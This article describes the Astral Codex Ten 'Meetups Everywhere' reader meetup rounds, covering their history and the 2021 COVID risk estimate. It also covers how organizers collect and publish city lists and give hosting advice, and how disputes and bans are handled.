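# Astral Codex Ten Meetups Everywhere since 2021: how the rounds are run and how far they have grown

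## What Meetups Everywhere is and how it returned in 2021

Meetups Everywhere, also called ACX Everywhere, is a recurring series of in-person meetups for readers of Astral Codex Ten (ACX), the blog Scott Alexander has written on the newsletter platform Substack since 2021. Alexander asks for volunteer organizers, each volunteer picks a time and place in their own city, and Alexander publishes the full list on the blog. Anyone who reads the list may attend. A round runs from the call for organizers to the last meetup on the list.

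Alexander is an American psychiatrist who writes under his first and middle names. According to a short biography on the EA Forum, he is the author of ACX and its predecessor, Slate Star Codex (SSC), and first wrote as "Yvain" on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community (people who want to reason more accurately and discuss how to do so). The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good for others with a given amount of money or time. These audiences overlap a good deal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021), that year's city list, the Frankfurt host noted that the meetup would coincide with the first meeting of a local effective altruism group. The meetups are social, though, and mostly consist of people talking in a park.

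### The problem a round solves

A city might have a dozen ACX readers who would all gladly go to a meetup someone else held, but who each believe nobody would come to their own. So no one holds a meetup, and no one finds out that the belief was wrong.

Deciding whether to attend a meetup is a coordination problem, because each reader's best choice depends on what the others will do. Expectations of either a poor or a good turnout can therefore be self-fulfilling. A reader commenting on Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (2019) had seen both in a local group, where the fear that only one or two people would come had fulfilled itself and trust in a decent crowd had helped to produce one.

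Some readers doubted that anyone would come to a meetup in their city. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten's 2021 call for organizers, a reader in Bryan/College Station, Texas, wondered whether to host, given that Houston, a far larger city, had drawn three people in 2019. The reader offered to host if even one person expressed interest. One person did, and the city appears in *Spring Meetups In Seventy Cities*, Astral Codex Ten's list for spring 2022. The host in Sofia warned in the 2021 list that there might not be another ACX reader in Bulgaria, but by the following spring Sofia had monthly meetups.

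A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, breaks the deadlock. It is an option people choose without talking to each other because each expects the others to choose it. Alexander's post supplies one for every city on the list. Because the post is public, unlike a private invitation, each reader knows that the others have seen the same time and place, and can reasonably expect company.

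In 2019, Mingyuan, who coordinated the meetups, picked a time and a coffee shop for some cities where nobody had volunteered to host. Alexander listed these meetups in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups 2019* (2019), with a warning that there would be no organizer and that perhaps no one else would come. The meetups in Brighton, Honolulu and Rio de Janeiro were each set for 2 PM on Saturday 21 September at a Starbucks. Attendees were to wear something blue on top so that they could recognise one another.

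Having only one date also matters. Suppose a city has 24 readers who each want to attend once a year (the numbers are invented). If they spread out evenly over twelve monthly meetups, each finds one other such reader there, but if they all choose the advertised meetup, each finds 23. The survey behind the 2019 retrospective is consistent with this. Turnout was about 1.6 times the usual even in cities that Alexander did not visit, although many hosts had only a vague idea of their usual turnout.

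One reader of the 2021 call thought it cult-like that the group's members needed their leader to arrange their get-togethers. Another replied on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander dictates nothing and that readers may meet on any other date, though fewer people would come. They prefer his date, this reader said, because he named it and they know how Schelling points work. The first reader took that as a concession. The second reader is right about the mechanics, since any announcement that the same people all saw would work as well, but Alexander owns the only channel that reaches them all.

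A city also needs someone to organize the meetup. Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022) mentions readers who had not volunteered the time before because they assumed a city as big as theirs would already have a host, so their cities got no meetup. Alexander therefore asks everyone who is willing to host to sign up, and chooses among them afterwards. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere*, the 2017 city list, includes the tip that nothing will get done without a Schelling point, or focal point, for who has to do it, and that for now this is the organizer.

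### Three rounds and a gap

That 2017 list covered 62 cities, with most of the meetups in April. The next round came in late summer, and Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups 2018* (2018) listed 85 cities and one ship. In 2019 Alexander added a tour of the United States, hoping to draw more people by attending and to learn how the groups worked. Nearly 1,500 people attended that round worldwide. He described the trip as exhausting because he had met so many people for about three minutes each.

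There was no round in 2020. Two things stood in the way, and either would probably have been enough.

Before Meetups Everywhere returned in 2021, the LessWrong post *Meetups in the era of COVID-19* recommended that organizers stop holding meetups immediately, wherever they lived. It argued that containment had failed and that cities with few cases would not stay that way for long. It also offered a Discord chat server so that groups could keep talking.

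Alexander deleted SSC in June 2020, after a New York Times technology reporter told him that a planned article, probably a friendly one, would print his real name (Alexander, 2020). He later wrote that he was negotiating with Substack and expected to start blogging again between October and January. This meant there was no blog to publish a city list on in late summer, the time of year when the 2018 list had gone out.

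The loss of the blog left local groups without a common advertisement, while the pandemic disrupted meeting in person. *Cambridge Virtual LW/SSC Meetup 4* (2020), a notice posted on 28 August 2020, announced a "Slate Star Codex (RIP)" meetup, online "due to the plague". The local group had outlived the blog, but the virus kept its members at home. Without the pandemic, groups like this one could have kept meeting in person, but even with the blog intact, Alexander could have advertised little more than video calls while the pandemic lasted.

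In the first post on the new blog, Alexander wrote that the closure had cost him a five-digit sum in advertising and reader donations, and that he had quit his day job to spare his colleagues the fallout.

### The 2021 round

By August 2021 the blog was back, but the pandemic was still going. Alexander's hesitation showed in the title of his call for organizers, Astral Codex Ten's *(Outdoor, Careful) Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021), which gave his reasons for going ahead. Surveys had found that 97% of his American readers were vaccinated, with similar figures in most other developed countries. People had also preferred the outdoor meetups in 2019. California, where he lives, allowed small and medium outdoor gatherings and restricted only those of 10,000 people or more. Vaccinated people were already going to baseball games and rock concerts, so a few dozen readers meeting in a park would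 not be unusual.

He asked that only vaccinated people attend, but admitted that he could not enforce it. He asked hosts to meet outdoors, in the evening if the days were too hot, or months later if the evenings were too. He recommended against holding meetups in Australia for the time being, and told readers elsewhere not to volunteer if a meetup would be illegal or "a terrible idea" where they lived. He asked people who were unvaccinated or immunocompromised, or who looked after a vulnerable relative, to think carefully before going.

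A reader soon commented that Hong Kong banned outdoor gatherings but allowed indoor ones, and had seen no local transmission for several weeks. Alexander then made an exception to the outdoor rule for hosts who could not meet outdoors, and left attendees to judge the risk of an indoor meetup for themselves.

He also made an estimate of the harm. MicroCovid.org, an online risk calculator, put the chance of catching COVID at a two-hour outdoor meeting of vaccinated people at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,500 per person. Alexander expected 500 to 1,000 people to take part worldwide. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives the range:

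- 500 × 1/5,000 = 0.1 expected cases
- 1,000 × 1/2,500 = 0.4 expected cases

Alexander therefore concluded that the event should cause fewer than one case in total. The risk to an individual looks less reassuring. The calculator measures risk in microcovids, each a one-in-a-million chance of infection, and its standard allowance is 200 a week. A single meetup would use 200 to 400, and the site classed it as high-risk. Alexander reported this too and left the decision to each reader.

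The estimate assumes that everyone present is vaccinated, that everyone stays outdoors, and that people leave after two hours. Two readers disagreed about the first assumption in the comments, though neither had data. One objected that the 97% covered only readers who had chosen to fill in a survey, and that such people may also be more likely to get vaccinated. The other thought this bias would matter less here, since people go to meetups for company and not out of conscientiousness.

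Alexander's attendance figure looks like the weakest input. The 2019 round had drawn 1,476 people, and he made the estimate before he knew that volunteers would come forward in 170 cities. Berkeley alone drew about 125 people, an eighth of his upper figure. However, the conclusion would hold even if attendance were much higher. A repeat of the 2019 attendance would give 0.3 to 0.6 expected cases, and even at the higher risk, it would take 2,500 people to reach one expected case. The risk per person could be a larger source of error, because it depends on how much virus is circulating in each city. The estimate also leaves out anyone infected at home by an attendee who caught the virus.

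On 5 September, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 188*, Alexander passed on a report that COVID might have spread at the Salt Lake City meetup. A few people had symptoms, and at least one had tested positive. He asked attendees to quarantine or get tested, and put an alert at the top of the city list. He added that, according to MicroCovid, a vaccinated person at an outdoor meetup with a known case had a 2% chance of getting sick, but that the risk might be higher because several people had reported symptoms.

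That 2% is 50 to 100 times the risk in the original estimate. If both numbers come from the same model, the ratio implies that an infected person would attend roughly 1 or 2% of meetups, so two or three such meetups across 170 cities would not have been surprising. Several infections at one meetup would be harder to reconcile with the estimate, but the report did not establish that anyone caught the virus there. Symptoms alone don't confirm an infection, and the person who tested positive may have been infected before arriving.

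Alexander had also announced a "very provisional" tour of 15 cities, four in the United States and eleven in Europe, which he had skipped in 2019. Most of the tour, and quite possibly all of it, took place. He was at the first stop, Berkeley, on 28 August. The next day, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 187* (2021), he thanked the organizers and followed up on conversations from the meetup. Boston and New York came a week later. On 12 September, the day after the date set for Washington, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 189* (2021) that he was away visiting meetups and that Lisbon was next.

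Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 190* then gave dates for the ten remaining cities, from Madrid to Edinburgh, and Alexander offered to fit in Amsterdam on a weeknight after readers there asked. He announced the stops in pairs, weekend by weekend, and *Open Thread 195 + Cambridge/Edinburgh Meetups This Weekend* included a last-second change of venue. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thanked him for being at the Cambridge meetup. For most of the other European stops, the evidence is his announcement and his thanks to readers in *Open Thread 196* for putting up with fewer posts "while I was in Europe". The following year he called touring fun but tiring and planned a much smaller trip, mainly within California.

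### A second round in spring

The 2021 round took place only in the autumn. In April 2022 Alexander added a spring round, with meetups in about seventy cities between mid-April and early June. On Astral Codex Ten he again gave the Schelling point argument, that many people want to go to a meetup only a few times a year, and want to go to the same large ones as other people who go that rarely. With only one well-advertised date a year, people who wanted to go twice had no obvious second date.

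Adding a spring round could have drawn people away from the autumn one. Alexander therefore asked readers who wanted only one meetup a year to go in autumn, and those who wanted two to go to both.

By then the outdoor rule was less strictly observed. Hosts listed pubs, coffee shops and a shopping-mall food court, though the Cologne host still required vaccination and a same-day test. The spring round returned the next year. In *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2023*, Alexander (2023) explained that twice a year he makes a bigger deal than usual of the local groups' meetups so that people who don't attend regularly can come.

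## How a round is organized and announced

A good deal of spreadsheet work goes on between the two blog posts of each round, the call for organizers and the city list.

### The calendar

In the call *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026), Alexander gave volunteers until 26 March to fill in a form and planned to publish the list a day or so later. Hosts could choose any date from 1 April to 31 May. The autumn rounds follow the same pattern, as in the 2025 call, *Fall Meetups Everywhere*.

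| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form due | 23 August | 26 March |
| List planned for | about 24 August | about 27 March |
| List published | 29 August | 31 March |
| Meetups | 1 September to 31 October | 1 April to 31 May |

The planned dates hardly change from year to year, but the list does not always come out on time. *Meetups Everywhere Fall 2024* (2024) gives 22 August as the deadline for the form and 23 August as the date for the list. A group in North Carolina told its members on 29 August 2025, in *[SPECIAL] Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025), that the list had come out that day, five days late. The spring 2026 list was four days late. The schedule leaves only one day to check and format the entries for more than 180 cities, which may explain the delays.

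A delay matters most to the earliest meetups. Alexander advises hosts to leave at least a week after the list comes out, but not so long that people forget, and recommends mid-April or early May. A host who chose Saturday 4 April 2026, expecting eight days' notice, got four. *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) also lists a Beijing meetup on Friday 3 April, whose host asked anyone interested to send a text before 1 April. It was already 1 April in Beijing, or very nearly, when the post went up.

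### Why almost anyone can host

Volunteers fill in a Google form with a location, a date and time, and an email address for questions. In *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026*, Alexander writes that anyone who can do this and then show up has "the minimum skill necessary" to host, and he recommends that they volunteer.

Extra volunteers cause Alexander little trouble, since he or Skyler, the Meetups Czar, can pick one. He tells people who are afraid of taking the job from someone more deserving that he would rather have unexcited and unqualified people sign up than have nobody available. A mediocre host does little harm, since most people come to talk to each other.

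Readers who are thinking of hosting can also check a public spreadsheet of the cities that already have a host. Alexander links to it with a warning about the bystander effect. In earlier rounds, some big cities had no meetup because people left the organizing to others.

In spring 2026, a reader in Nashville saw that no meetup was planned there and worried that only they and two friends read the blog in the city. The reader offered to host if anyone replied, and two people did. When the list came out, a commenter wrote that they were looking forward to the Nashville meetup.

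The sheet is always somewhat out of date because Skyler checks each entry by hand before adding the city. One early visitor found it blank because the call had gone up a little after midnight where Skyler lives, and he had not yet started on the entries. A city missing from the sheet may already have a volunteer, but signing up anyway does no harm.

The list can omit even an active group. San Francisco was missing from the spring 2026 list when it was first published, and Skyler at first said that nobody had volunteered and that the city's monthly meetups seemed to have petered out. Readers there objected that the group had not missed a month in years. It had only stopped using the mailing list that Skyler was watching. One reader guessed that the usual organizers had forgotten to send in the form. Skyler apologized and offered to email the organizers, and the city got an event page for the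 round, *San Francisco ACX Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026).

San Francisco already had people organizing meetups, so its failure was different from the bystander effect. Alexander asks leaders of existing groups to fill in the form like everyone else, partly because he otherwise can't be sure they are still active, and partly because he needs a date to advertise.

### One host per city

The form includes a few short questions about how excited and qualified each volunteer is, so volunteers largely rate themselves. Alexander and Skyler use the answers to help choose between rival volunteers. In a city without a permanent group, Alexander gives priority to someone who wants to start one. An existing ACX group nominates one of its regular meetings as the official meetup.

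Groups from related communities, such as LessWrong and effective altruism, may also apply, but Alexander might choose an ACX meetup over theirs if he finds one. He writes in *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* that this depends on whether the group is mainly social or mainly practical, meaning that it does "rationality/altruism/etc activism". He thinks such work is good for the group but not really appropriate for what he is trying to do. He doesn't say why, but occasional attendees would presumably get little out of a practical group's planning session.

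The preference is mild in practice. The Copenhagen meetup in *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* had existential risk from AI as its theme, but the host welcomed everyone and every topic. In Hobart, the host planned to combine the meetup with the local effective altruism group, which had grown out of an earlier ACX meetup. People who hate the blog are welcome to attend, but Alexander tries not to pick them as hosts.

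Skyler also has to decide what counts as one city. He often lists only one meetup within 30 to 60 minutes' travel, because he wants one big meetup that everyone goes to rather than several small ones. Two advertised meetups in the same city would spoil the Schelling point. He wrote a program to check how far apart the proposed meetups are. The rule applies only to these rounds, and he encourages people at the big meetups to stand up and ask who would like a regular one closer to home.

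In the comments on the spring 2026 call, a reader in south-east London said the London meetup was well organized but busy and overwhelming, and wanted a smaller one around Beckenham or Crystal Palace. Skyler explained the distance rule, and the reader worked out that Beckenham would just about qualify, since the train to Shoreditch takes an hour. The reader proposed looking for interest at the next London social. Another commenter pointed out that the people who most want a south London meetup would not be there to ask, because they find the existing venue inconvenient.

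The same objection applies to Skyler's suggestion, because asking for volunteers at a big meetup reaches only the people who traveled to it. He accepted that the locals knew the geography better than he did, and said he was open to adding a second meetup if they thought people would not travel to the first.

### Who does the work

Alexander writes or approves the posts, which go out to his readers, and the coordinator does most of the other work. Mingyuan had been coordinator since the days of Slate Star Codex and still was in autumn 2022, when the city list on Astral Codex Ten gave the title as "ACX meetups coordinator". The *Skyler* entry in an index of the blog's archive dates the first mention of the new Meetups Czar, "Skyler from the Boston group", to 30 January 2023.

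Skyler collects the volunteers in a spreadsheet, formats the list, keeps advice ready for new hosts, and does the accounts. He also handles complaints that local organizers can't settle themselves. He updates the call each time with new links and small improvements to the text. He is in the byline of the meetup posts so that Substack notifies him of comments, some of which are questions he can answer.

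Most entries reach his spreadsheet through the form, and a few by email. Just before publication, he runs two small programs on it. One produces the text of the city list, which he pastes into a draft for Alexander and partly formats by hand, because the editor doesn't bold the right words automatically. The draft's introduction names the meetups Alexander plans to attend. In the spring 2026 call, Alexander expected to attend only Berkeley, but by the time the list came out he had provisionally added Zagreb.

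The other program produces a data file for LessWrong. Someone on the LessWrong team checks the file, makes adjustments and tests it against the site's database. When Alexander publishes the post, the team runs the import, which creates an event page for every meetup that lacks one and soon afterwards fills a map on the site's community page. Each event page belongs to the account with the host's email address. Hosts who have never used LessWrong can still volunteer, then take over their page by creating an account with that address.

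### What the list looks like

*Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* lists a contact name, contact details, a time, a location and map coordinates for each meetup. Many entries also have a link to the local group's chat or mailing list, and a line of notes. Most hosts give an email address, but the host in Baghdad gave a Telegram name and the host in Mangu, Nigeria, gave a LinkedIn profile. The email addresses have brackets around the @ sign and the dots, and some chat links have "remove this bit" in the middle, presumably to stop spammers from collecting them automatically.

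The notes contain whatever a host thinks readers should know. For example, the host in Tel Aviv chose a lawn near an underground car park where people could shelter during a missile alert. Official rules allowed gatherings of fewer than 50 people if they had such a shelter, and the host warned that the meetup might have to move if the rules changed.

Finding the right entry has become easier since 2021. That September, in *Open Thread 191 + Madrid/Zurich Meetups This Weekend*, Alexander sent readers to a separate spreadsheet to find their nearest meetup. He gave the Madrid location as "picture.proceeds.turned", a code from what3words, a mapping service that identifies each place by three words. The 2026 entries instead use Plus Codes, short strings of letters and digits that work in Google Maps. One reader found that the links built from these codes did not open properly, and another suggested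 pasting the code itself into the search bar.

In 2022 Alexander grouped the cities under six headings, with Canada and the United States separate, and linked to the LessWrong map. The next autumn's list, *Meetups Everywhere 2023* (2023), used five regions based on continents and sorted the American cities by state. It included a searchable table on the database service Airtable. The regions in *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (2025) and the spring 2026 list are nearly the same, except that Central America now explicitly shares a heading with North America.

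### Late entries and errors

Soon after the post goes up, people who notice that their city has no meetup ask Skyler to add one, and he usually does. The host in Columbus, Ohio, filled in the form only a few days before the spring 2026 list came out and was left off it, then put the details in a comment, and Skyler added them. In autumn 2025 Alexander used *Open Thread 401*, one of his weekly discussion posts, to announce late additions in Aachen, Lviv and Malaga and to name the cities with meetups that week.

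Every change creates a problem because by then the same information is in three places: the spreadsheet Skyler uses to send reminders and surveys, the blog post most readers look at, and LessWrong's event pages. Hosts can edit only the event page, and Skyler isn't notified when they do. He tries to keep at least the spreadsheet and the post in agreement. He thinks the spreadsheet and LessWrong could update each other automatically, but he had spent that year's programming time on the distance checker and LessWrong's new database.

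Substack also emails the list to subscribers, and nobody can correct that copy. When a host realized too late that the list showed their email address, despite a warning on the form, Skyler could offer only to change the post, because the email had already gone out. Alexander is also conscious of how much he sends. In *Open Thread 397*, just after the autumn 2025 list, he explained that he had held back a review to avoid sending three emails in twenty-four hours.

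The Moscow host entered 4 May 2026 for a meetup on 4 April, and noticed the mistake the day before the meetup. Skyler corrected the post, but anyone relying on the email would have arrived a month late, so the host considered holding a second meetup for them. One reader complained of turning up when there was no meetup, because the published date had only been a placeholder.

Corrections to the post can be incomplete too. After the Bangkok venue closed temporarily, the host's wife asked for a new location and Skyler changed it, but the map code still pointed to the old venue, with a note that new coordinates were coming.

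The North Carolina group, which covers the Research Triangle around Raleigh and Durham, was missing from the August 2025 announcement. In *[SPECIAL] Meetups Everywhere 2025* its organizer blamed a clerical error and promised to get it fixed. The group still invited members to a brewery lawn in Durham on 4 October as part of the round, in *Fall Megameetup Official Announcement* (2025). Alexander included Raleigh-Durham among that week's meetups in *Open Thread 401*, so readers who don't follow the local mailing list could still hear of it.

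A smaller error on some pages is naming the previous round's season, which suggests that someone forgot to update a template. The LessWrong page for the autumn 2025 meetup in Dallas, *Dallas* (Ethan, 2025), described it as that year's spring meetup, and the San Francisco page for spring 2026 described that meetup as the autumn one. Skyler has blamed some of his own copying mistakes on a process with too many manual steps.

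### Surveys and reimbursement

Attendees can send compliments and complaints through a feedback form linked at the top of the list. Skyler surveys the hosts and aims to email each one within a week of their meetup. Their answers supply the attendance figures in a sheet that Alexander links to in the next call, so volunteers can see how many people came last time. Skyler says half the purpose of the sheet is to warn hosts in cities where few or no people are likely to come.

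Hosts can ask Skyler to reimburse them for name tags, food, drinks and similar things. In *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026*, Alexander warned that payments would probably go out more slowly than the year before. Skyler confirmed this when a reader asked whether it was still true. According to the city list, he would also be slower than usual to answer email.

Alexander does not say in the call where the money comes from. Hosts pay first and claim the money back later, so a delay matters more to someone feeding a crowd than to someone who has bought a pack of name tags. Some hosts take on larger costs. The host in Jos, Nigeria, promised to provide food and pay everyone's entrance fee to a wildlife park, and the host in Singapore offered to cover snacks until 5:30 PM, after which people would pay for their own dinner.

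### Another blog's version

In summer 2026 the essayist Henrik Karlsson organized a similar round for readers of his blog, Escaping Flatland. Readers had been looking for each other in the blog's chat and had already held first meetups in Copenhagen and New York. In *Meetups in July and August 2026*, Karlsson (2026) announced two posts to help them coordinate. The first had a Google form for volunteers, a list of common questions and a deadline of 23 June. He also encouraged readers to find each other in the comments.

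The second post, *Escaping Flatland meetups summer 2026* (2026), listed meetups in 47 cities in 22 countries. It was the blog's first round, and Karlsson told readers that everyone would be new to it. He welcomed them with the same words Alexander had used that spring: "If you're reading this, you're invited."

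## How to host a listed meetup

The city list gives the time and place of each meetup, and the host handles the rest. In *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026*, Alexander asks hosts for little more than a time, a place and a sign. He and his coordinators also give plenty of optional advice, much of it from attendees. In *Meetup advice sequence intro*, Mingyuan (2021) described surveying more than 500 organizers and attendees over several years. Their answers mostly covered venues, attendance and advertising, activities, and the social environment.

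### Choosing a date

Weekends suit most people, and Alexander suggests that hosts in college towns avoid graduation. The Leipzig host chose Monday 6 April 2026, which was Easter Monday and six days after the list came out, one day less notice than Alexander recommends. Three regulars came, out of the 23 people in the group's Telegram chat, but no newcomers did. The holiday and the short notice may both have reduced turnout, though one meetup isn't enough to tell whether either did.

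Holding a meetup around the time of another local event can bring in more people. *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* listed Alexander's Berkeley meetup for 10 June, after the round's official end. It came shortly after LessOnline, a gathering of rationalist writers and readers, and the hosts expected many out-of-town visitors.

### Choosing a venue

Hosts are bad at predicting how many people will come. In 2019 the Boston organizers had people bet on attendance in a prediction market, and Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex that they were still off by a factor of two. A venue should therefore have room for a much bigger crowd than the host expects, which favors parks and food courts.

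Alexander also wants the venue to be easy to reach and quiet enough for conversation, with toilets, seating, food and water available. Parks have enough space but no shelter. The Hamburg host chose a spot by a park pond, named a café within walking distance in case of rain, and invited families because children could play there.

Cafés work for smaller groups, but space is tighter. The Eindhoven host asked for RSVPs because the café was only mid-sized. Bars are often loud and may turn away college students and parents with children, though the Albuquerque host found a brewery that welcomed children and allowed outside food.

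A private home is quiet, but Alexander will publish its address online. The Asheville host listed only a residential community and asked readers to RSVP for details, saying the exact location depended on the weather. The same method would keep a home address off the list.

Alexander concluded from his 2019 tour that tables and chairs "kill big meetups". People sat down at a restaurant or picnic table, talked to the three or four people nearest them, and stayed there. When he made everyone move from the picnic tables to the rest of the park, they wandered until they found a conversation they liked.

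Guests can change conversations more easily when they're standing, because switching seats at a full table requires someone else to give one up. A big meetup still needs some chairs for people who can't stand all afternoon, but the host shouldn't seat everyone. Alexander warned that his lessons might not apply to tiny meetups, because he had deliberately visited the biggest ones. Five people at a café table, for example, are already close enough to talk to each other.

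### Writing the listing

In 2019 Alexander wrote in his meetup descriptions that readers should come even if they felt awkward, weren't typical readers, or worried that people wouldn't like them. He called this the "welcomeness sentence". During the tour, many people told him it was the only reason they had come. One Slate Star Codex commenter decided to attend a meetup after reading it, but had a scheduling conflict.

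Comparing listings with and without the sentence would give stronger evidence. Alexander gave no count, and he heard only from people who had come and were willing to approach him. But they repeatedly volunteered the same specific reason. Adding the sentence takes almost no effort, and Alexander's only condition is that it be true.

Hosts still copy it, as the Stockholm host did almost word for word in spring 2026, adding that being a little nervous is more normal than not. Karlsson also reassured readers who had never been to any meetup. Skyler applies the same condition to "Kids welcome!", which he recommends only to hosts who have thought about whether children would be all right at the venue.

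Readers don't have to RSVP unless the listing tells them to. Many hosts ask for RSVPs so they can order food or warn people about a change of plan. The Auckland host joked that people should RSVP so they would feel obligated to follow through. The Ahmedabad host asked for an email but told anyone who saw the listing late to come without waiting for a reply.

### Being easy to find

The most common complaint Skyler hears is probably that people had trouble finding the meetup. Newcomers don't know what anyone in the group looks like, so they can't tell whether a dozen people chatting in a park are the meetup.

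Hosts usually mark the meetup with a sign that reads "ACX MEETUP". For indoor meetups, Skyler recommends signs on the doors as well. He also recommends a silly hat, and promised to wear a tall striped one at his own meetup in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Other hosts in the spring 2026 list told people to look for a yellow tartan cap in Belfast and a copy of the book *Deep Utopia* on a table in Helsinki. The host in Perth, who is blind, asked people to look for the sign and announce themselves.

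Good directions also prevent likely mistakes. The Stockholm host explained that "the blue gate" meant the actual gate, not the café of the same name. In Toronto, where protests and other events sometimes close the building, the host promised to wait outside for half an hour before moving. The Bremen host used the location line to promise a sign but forgot to name the place, so readers had only the map code.

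Last-minute changes are harder to communicate. In autumn 2025 the Chicago group couldn't use its planned spot and moved down the street. Someone posted the new location in the comments on the city list during the meetup, but attendees would have had to think to look there. Another reader commented from the Hyderabad meeting place that nobody was there again.

### Starting conversations

A host can help by greeting people as they arrive. A recent post is easy to talk about, since they probably read the blog. Alexander also suggests that people write topics on their name tags, or that the host leave out index cards with questions such as how many feet of giraffe neck there are in the world.

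Scott Alexander warns hosts against compulsory activities, such as making everyone sit through a PowerPoint presentation. In 2022 he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that if hosts organized some kind of "fun" "event" at a first meetup, it would probably just be annoying, because people who came to talk would have to stop. He doesn't object to a table of games for those who want it.

Established groups often plan more. For spring 2026, the San Francisco group met in a co-working space and offered another round of lightning talks (short, informal presentations). Speakers signed up in advance, and slides were optional. Copenhagen set AI risk as an optional theme. The Freiburg host suggested some reading but told people to come even if they hadn't done it. Bremen came closer to a compulsory activity, inviting everyone to bring a favorite joke, poem, gadget or piece of trivia and explain why it was awesome.

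Unplanned conversation can be shallow. Alexander found many of the 2019 meetups "kind of superficial", because people discussed their jobs or a favorite post and then went home. A commenter from Stockholm said their group began with an article, talked about it for a few minutes and drifted to something related, which went deeper than talking about jobs. A host from the southern Bay Area replied to the thread that assigned reading would make them less interested in coming. Newcomers seem more likely to share that reaction, so it makes sense to save the reading for later meetups.

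### Collecting contacts and arranging the next meetup

Skyler recommends sticky name tags and a few markers. The tags help people learn names and show who is there for the meetup and who is just standing nearby.

A sign-up form lets the host invite people again. Without one, members of a new group may have to wait for Alexander's next city list to find each other. Pen and paper will do, but Skyler prefers a QR code that opens a Google form, because handwriting can be hard to read. In 2019 hosts reported 339 new names on their mailing lists. The true number was probably higher, since most hosts had no list or gave no figure, including some who had no sign-up sheet and "just asked people for their emails".

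The 2022 tips also suggested mentioning reciprocity.io, a friend-finding and dating site for rationalists. The spring 2026 tips leave it out.

In both *Meetups Everywhere 2025* and the spring 2026 list, Alexander advises hosts to arrange the next meetup before people go home, because it is easier than doing it later by email. In person, the host can propose a date and see at once who is free, but people who get an email may wait to see whether anyone else is going, which is the problem the round was meant to solve.

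The host doesn't have to run later meetups. Alexander recommends banging on something to get everyone's attention and asking whether anyone wants to become a regular organizer. He explains that once someone has hosted a meetup, other people defer to them and worry about stepping on their toes. Someone willing to take over may therefore never speak up unless asked.

### If nobody comes

Alexander advises hosts in cities with few readers to bring a friend or a book. In 2019 he sympathized with the host of a one-person meetup in Medellín, Colombia. The host replied in the comments that it had been great. Mingyuan had pointed out that the job only required going to a coffee shop with a book, which the host liked doing anyway. A couple of weeks later another reader got in touch, and the two got along well.

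Other hosts want to hear from someone before they go, so that they don't wait alone. The Baghdad host had tried several times without anyone coming, and in spring 2026 insisted that people make contact first. The Oklahoma City host would "only show up if someone RSVPs". This can save the host a wasted afternoon, but a reader who skips the notes could arrive to find nobody there. Hesitant readers also have to commit before knowing whether anyone else will come.

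### Stronger advice from two organizers

Jenn, an organizer in Waterloo, Canada, had run about a hundred rationality meetups in two years when she wrote a list of opinionated takes, which LessWrong's *Meetups and Local Communities (topic)* index dates to 20 December 2025. Her main advice is to avoid burnout. She would rather a city had mildly bad meetups indefinitely than ideal ones briefly, so she advises hosts to drop any task they hate, including providing food.

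She is much stricter about the meetup itself. She argues that a host should act as a "benevolent dictator", because otherwise some attendee will take over and do it worse. She asks people who dominate a discussion to talk less, for example 50% less, and she splits groups of more than eight people. She often assigns reading and makes few allowances for regulars who haven't done it.

Jenn joked that the Meetups Czar must give reasonable and responsible advice. In response, Skyler wrote *irresponsible and unreasonable takes on meetups organizing* under his LessWrong username, Screwtape. He wrote it at one in the morning, after about twelve hours' sleep in three days. Jenn commented that his takes were still quite responsible and reasonable.

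They agree that hosts should run meetups they enjoy and tell attendees plainly what to do. Skyler had just opened a weekend event by telling people to introduce themselves to a stranger, three times in a row. The third time, they also had to ask for the formula for Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

Their tastes differ, however. Skyler doesn't find reading groups much fun, so he doesn't organize them for himself. He put Boston's regular meetup on Wednesdays because that suited his schedule. Two of his meetups have had no attendees. One was a play reading of a rationalist *Hamlet*, which he planned to run again.

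Jenn's reading rule is compatible with Alexander's advice because it is meant for a different kind of meetup. In *Meetups Notes (Q1 2025)*, Jenn (2025) counted the spring and autumn ACX meetups among her group's "low-context" ones, which newcomers can join without preparation. Skyler's introductions were compulsory, but they took little time and got people talking, so they avoided the main problem with a presentation.

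His advice to suit yourself is harder to follow for a listed meetup, because most cities get only one listing. A host who picks an awkward time or an obscure subject may leave other readers with no advertised meetup they want to attend.

### Complaints and bans

Screwtape considers "they make this way less fun" a good enough reason to tell someone not to come to a meetup of a dozen people in the host's own apartment. He says this probably applies less to bigger and more official meetups.

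The LessWrong post *magic words and performative utterances* recommends that ACX organizers be ready to say "You are banned from this event", which needs no explanation. It compares a ban to a wedding vow because both take effect when the words are spoken. Giving a reason is sometimes right, but it also gives the banned person something to argue with.

Skyler has said he is not aware of any board of directors for ACX meetups, so as far as he knows, complaints go no higher than him. Some of the hosts he helps had discovered the blog only months before a conflict broke out in their group. The people involved often propose solutions that favor themselves. One critic on LessWrong argued that organizers need a way of judging advice that would work even if it came from their worst enemy. Skyler agreed in principle, but he could think of perhaps ten people who met that standard, and only two of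 them had any time for or interest in meetup conflicts.

A central ban also works only if hosts know about it. Alexander once banned someone from SSC meetups and recorded this in the blog's register of bans, which disappeared when he deleted the blog. He admitted he hadn't publicized the ban well, because he was trying not to destroy the person's reputation. A Berlin organizer pointed out that the host emails they had seen didn't mention bans.

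Skyler dealt more publicly with a dispute in Washington on the spring 2026 list. In a note under that city's entry, Skyler named a former host, said that any claim by this person to be running an ACX Everywhere meetup was false, and asked the person to stop using the names of both blogs. The note didn't include a reason. Readers had asked about the split in the comments on the autumn 2025 list and got conflicting accounts. One commenter who had looked into it said that privacy concerns would keep anyone from learning the full story.

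## How much it has grown: cities, attendance and lasting groups

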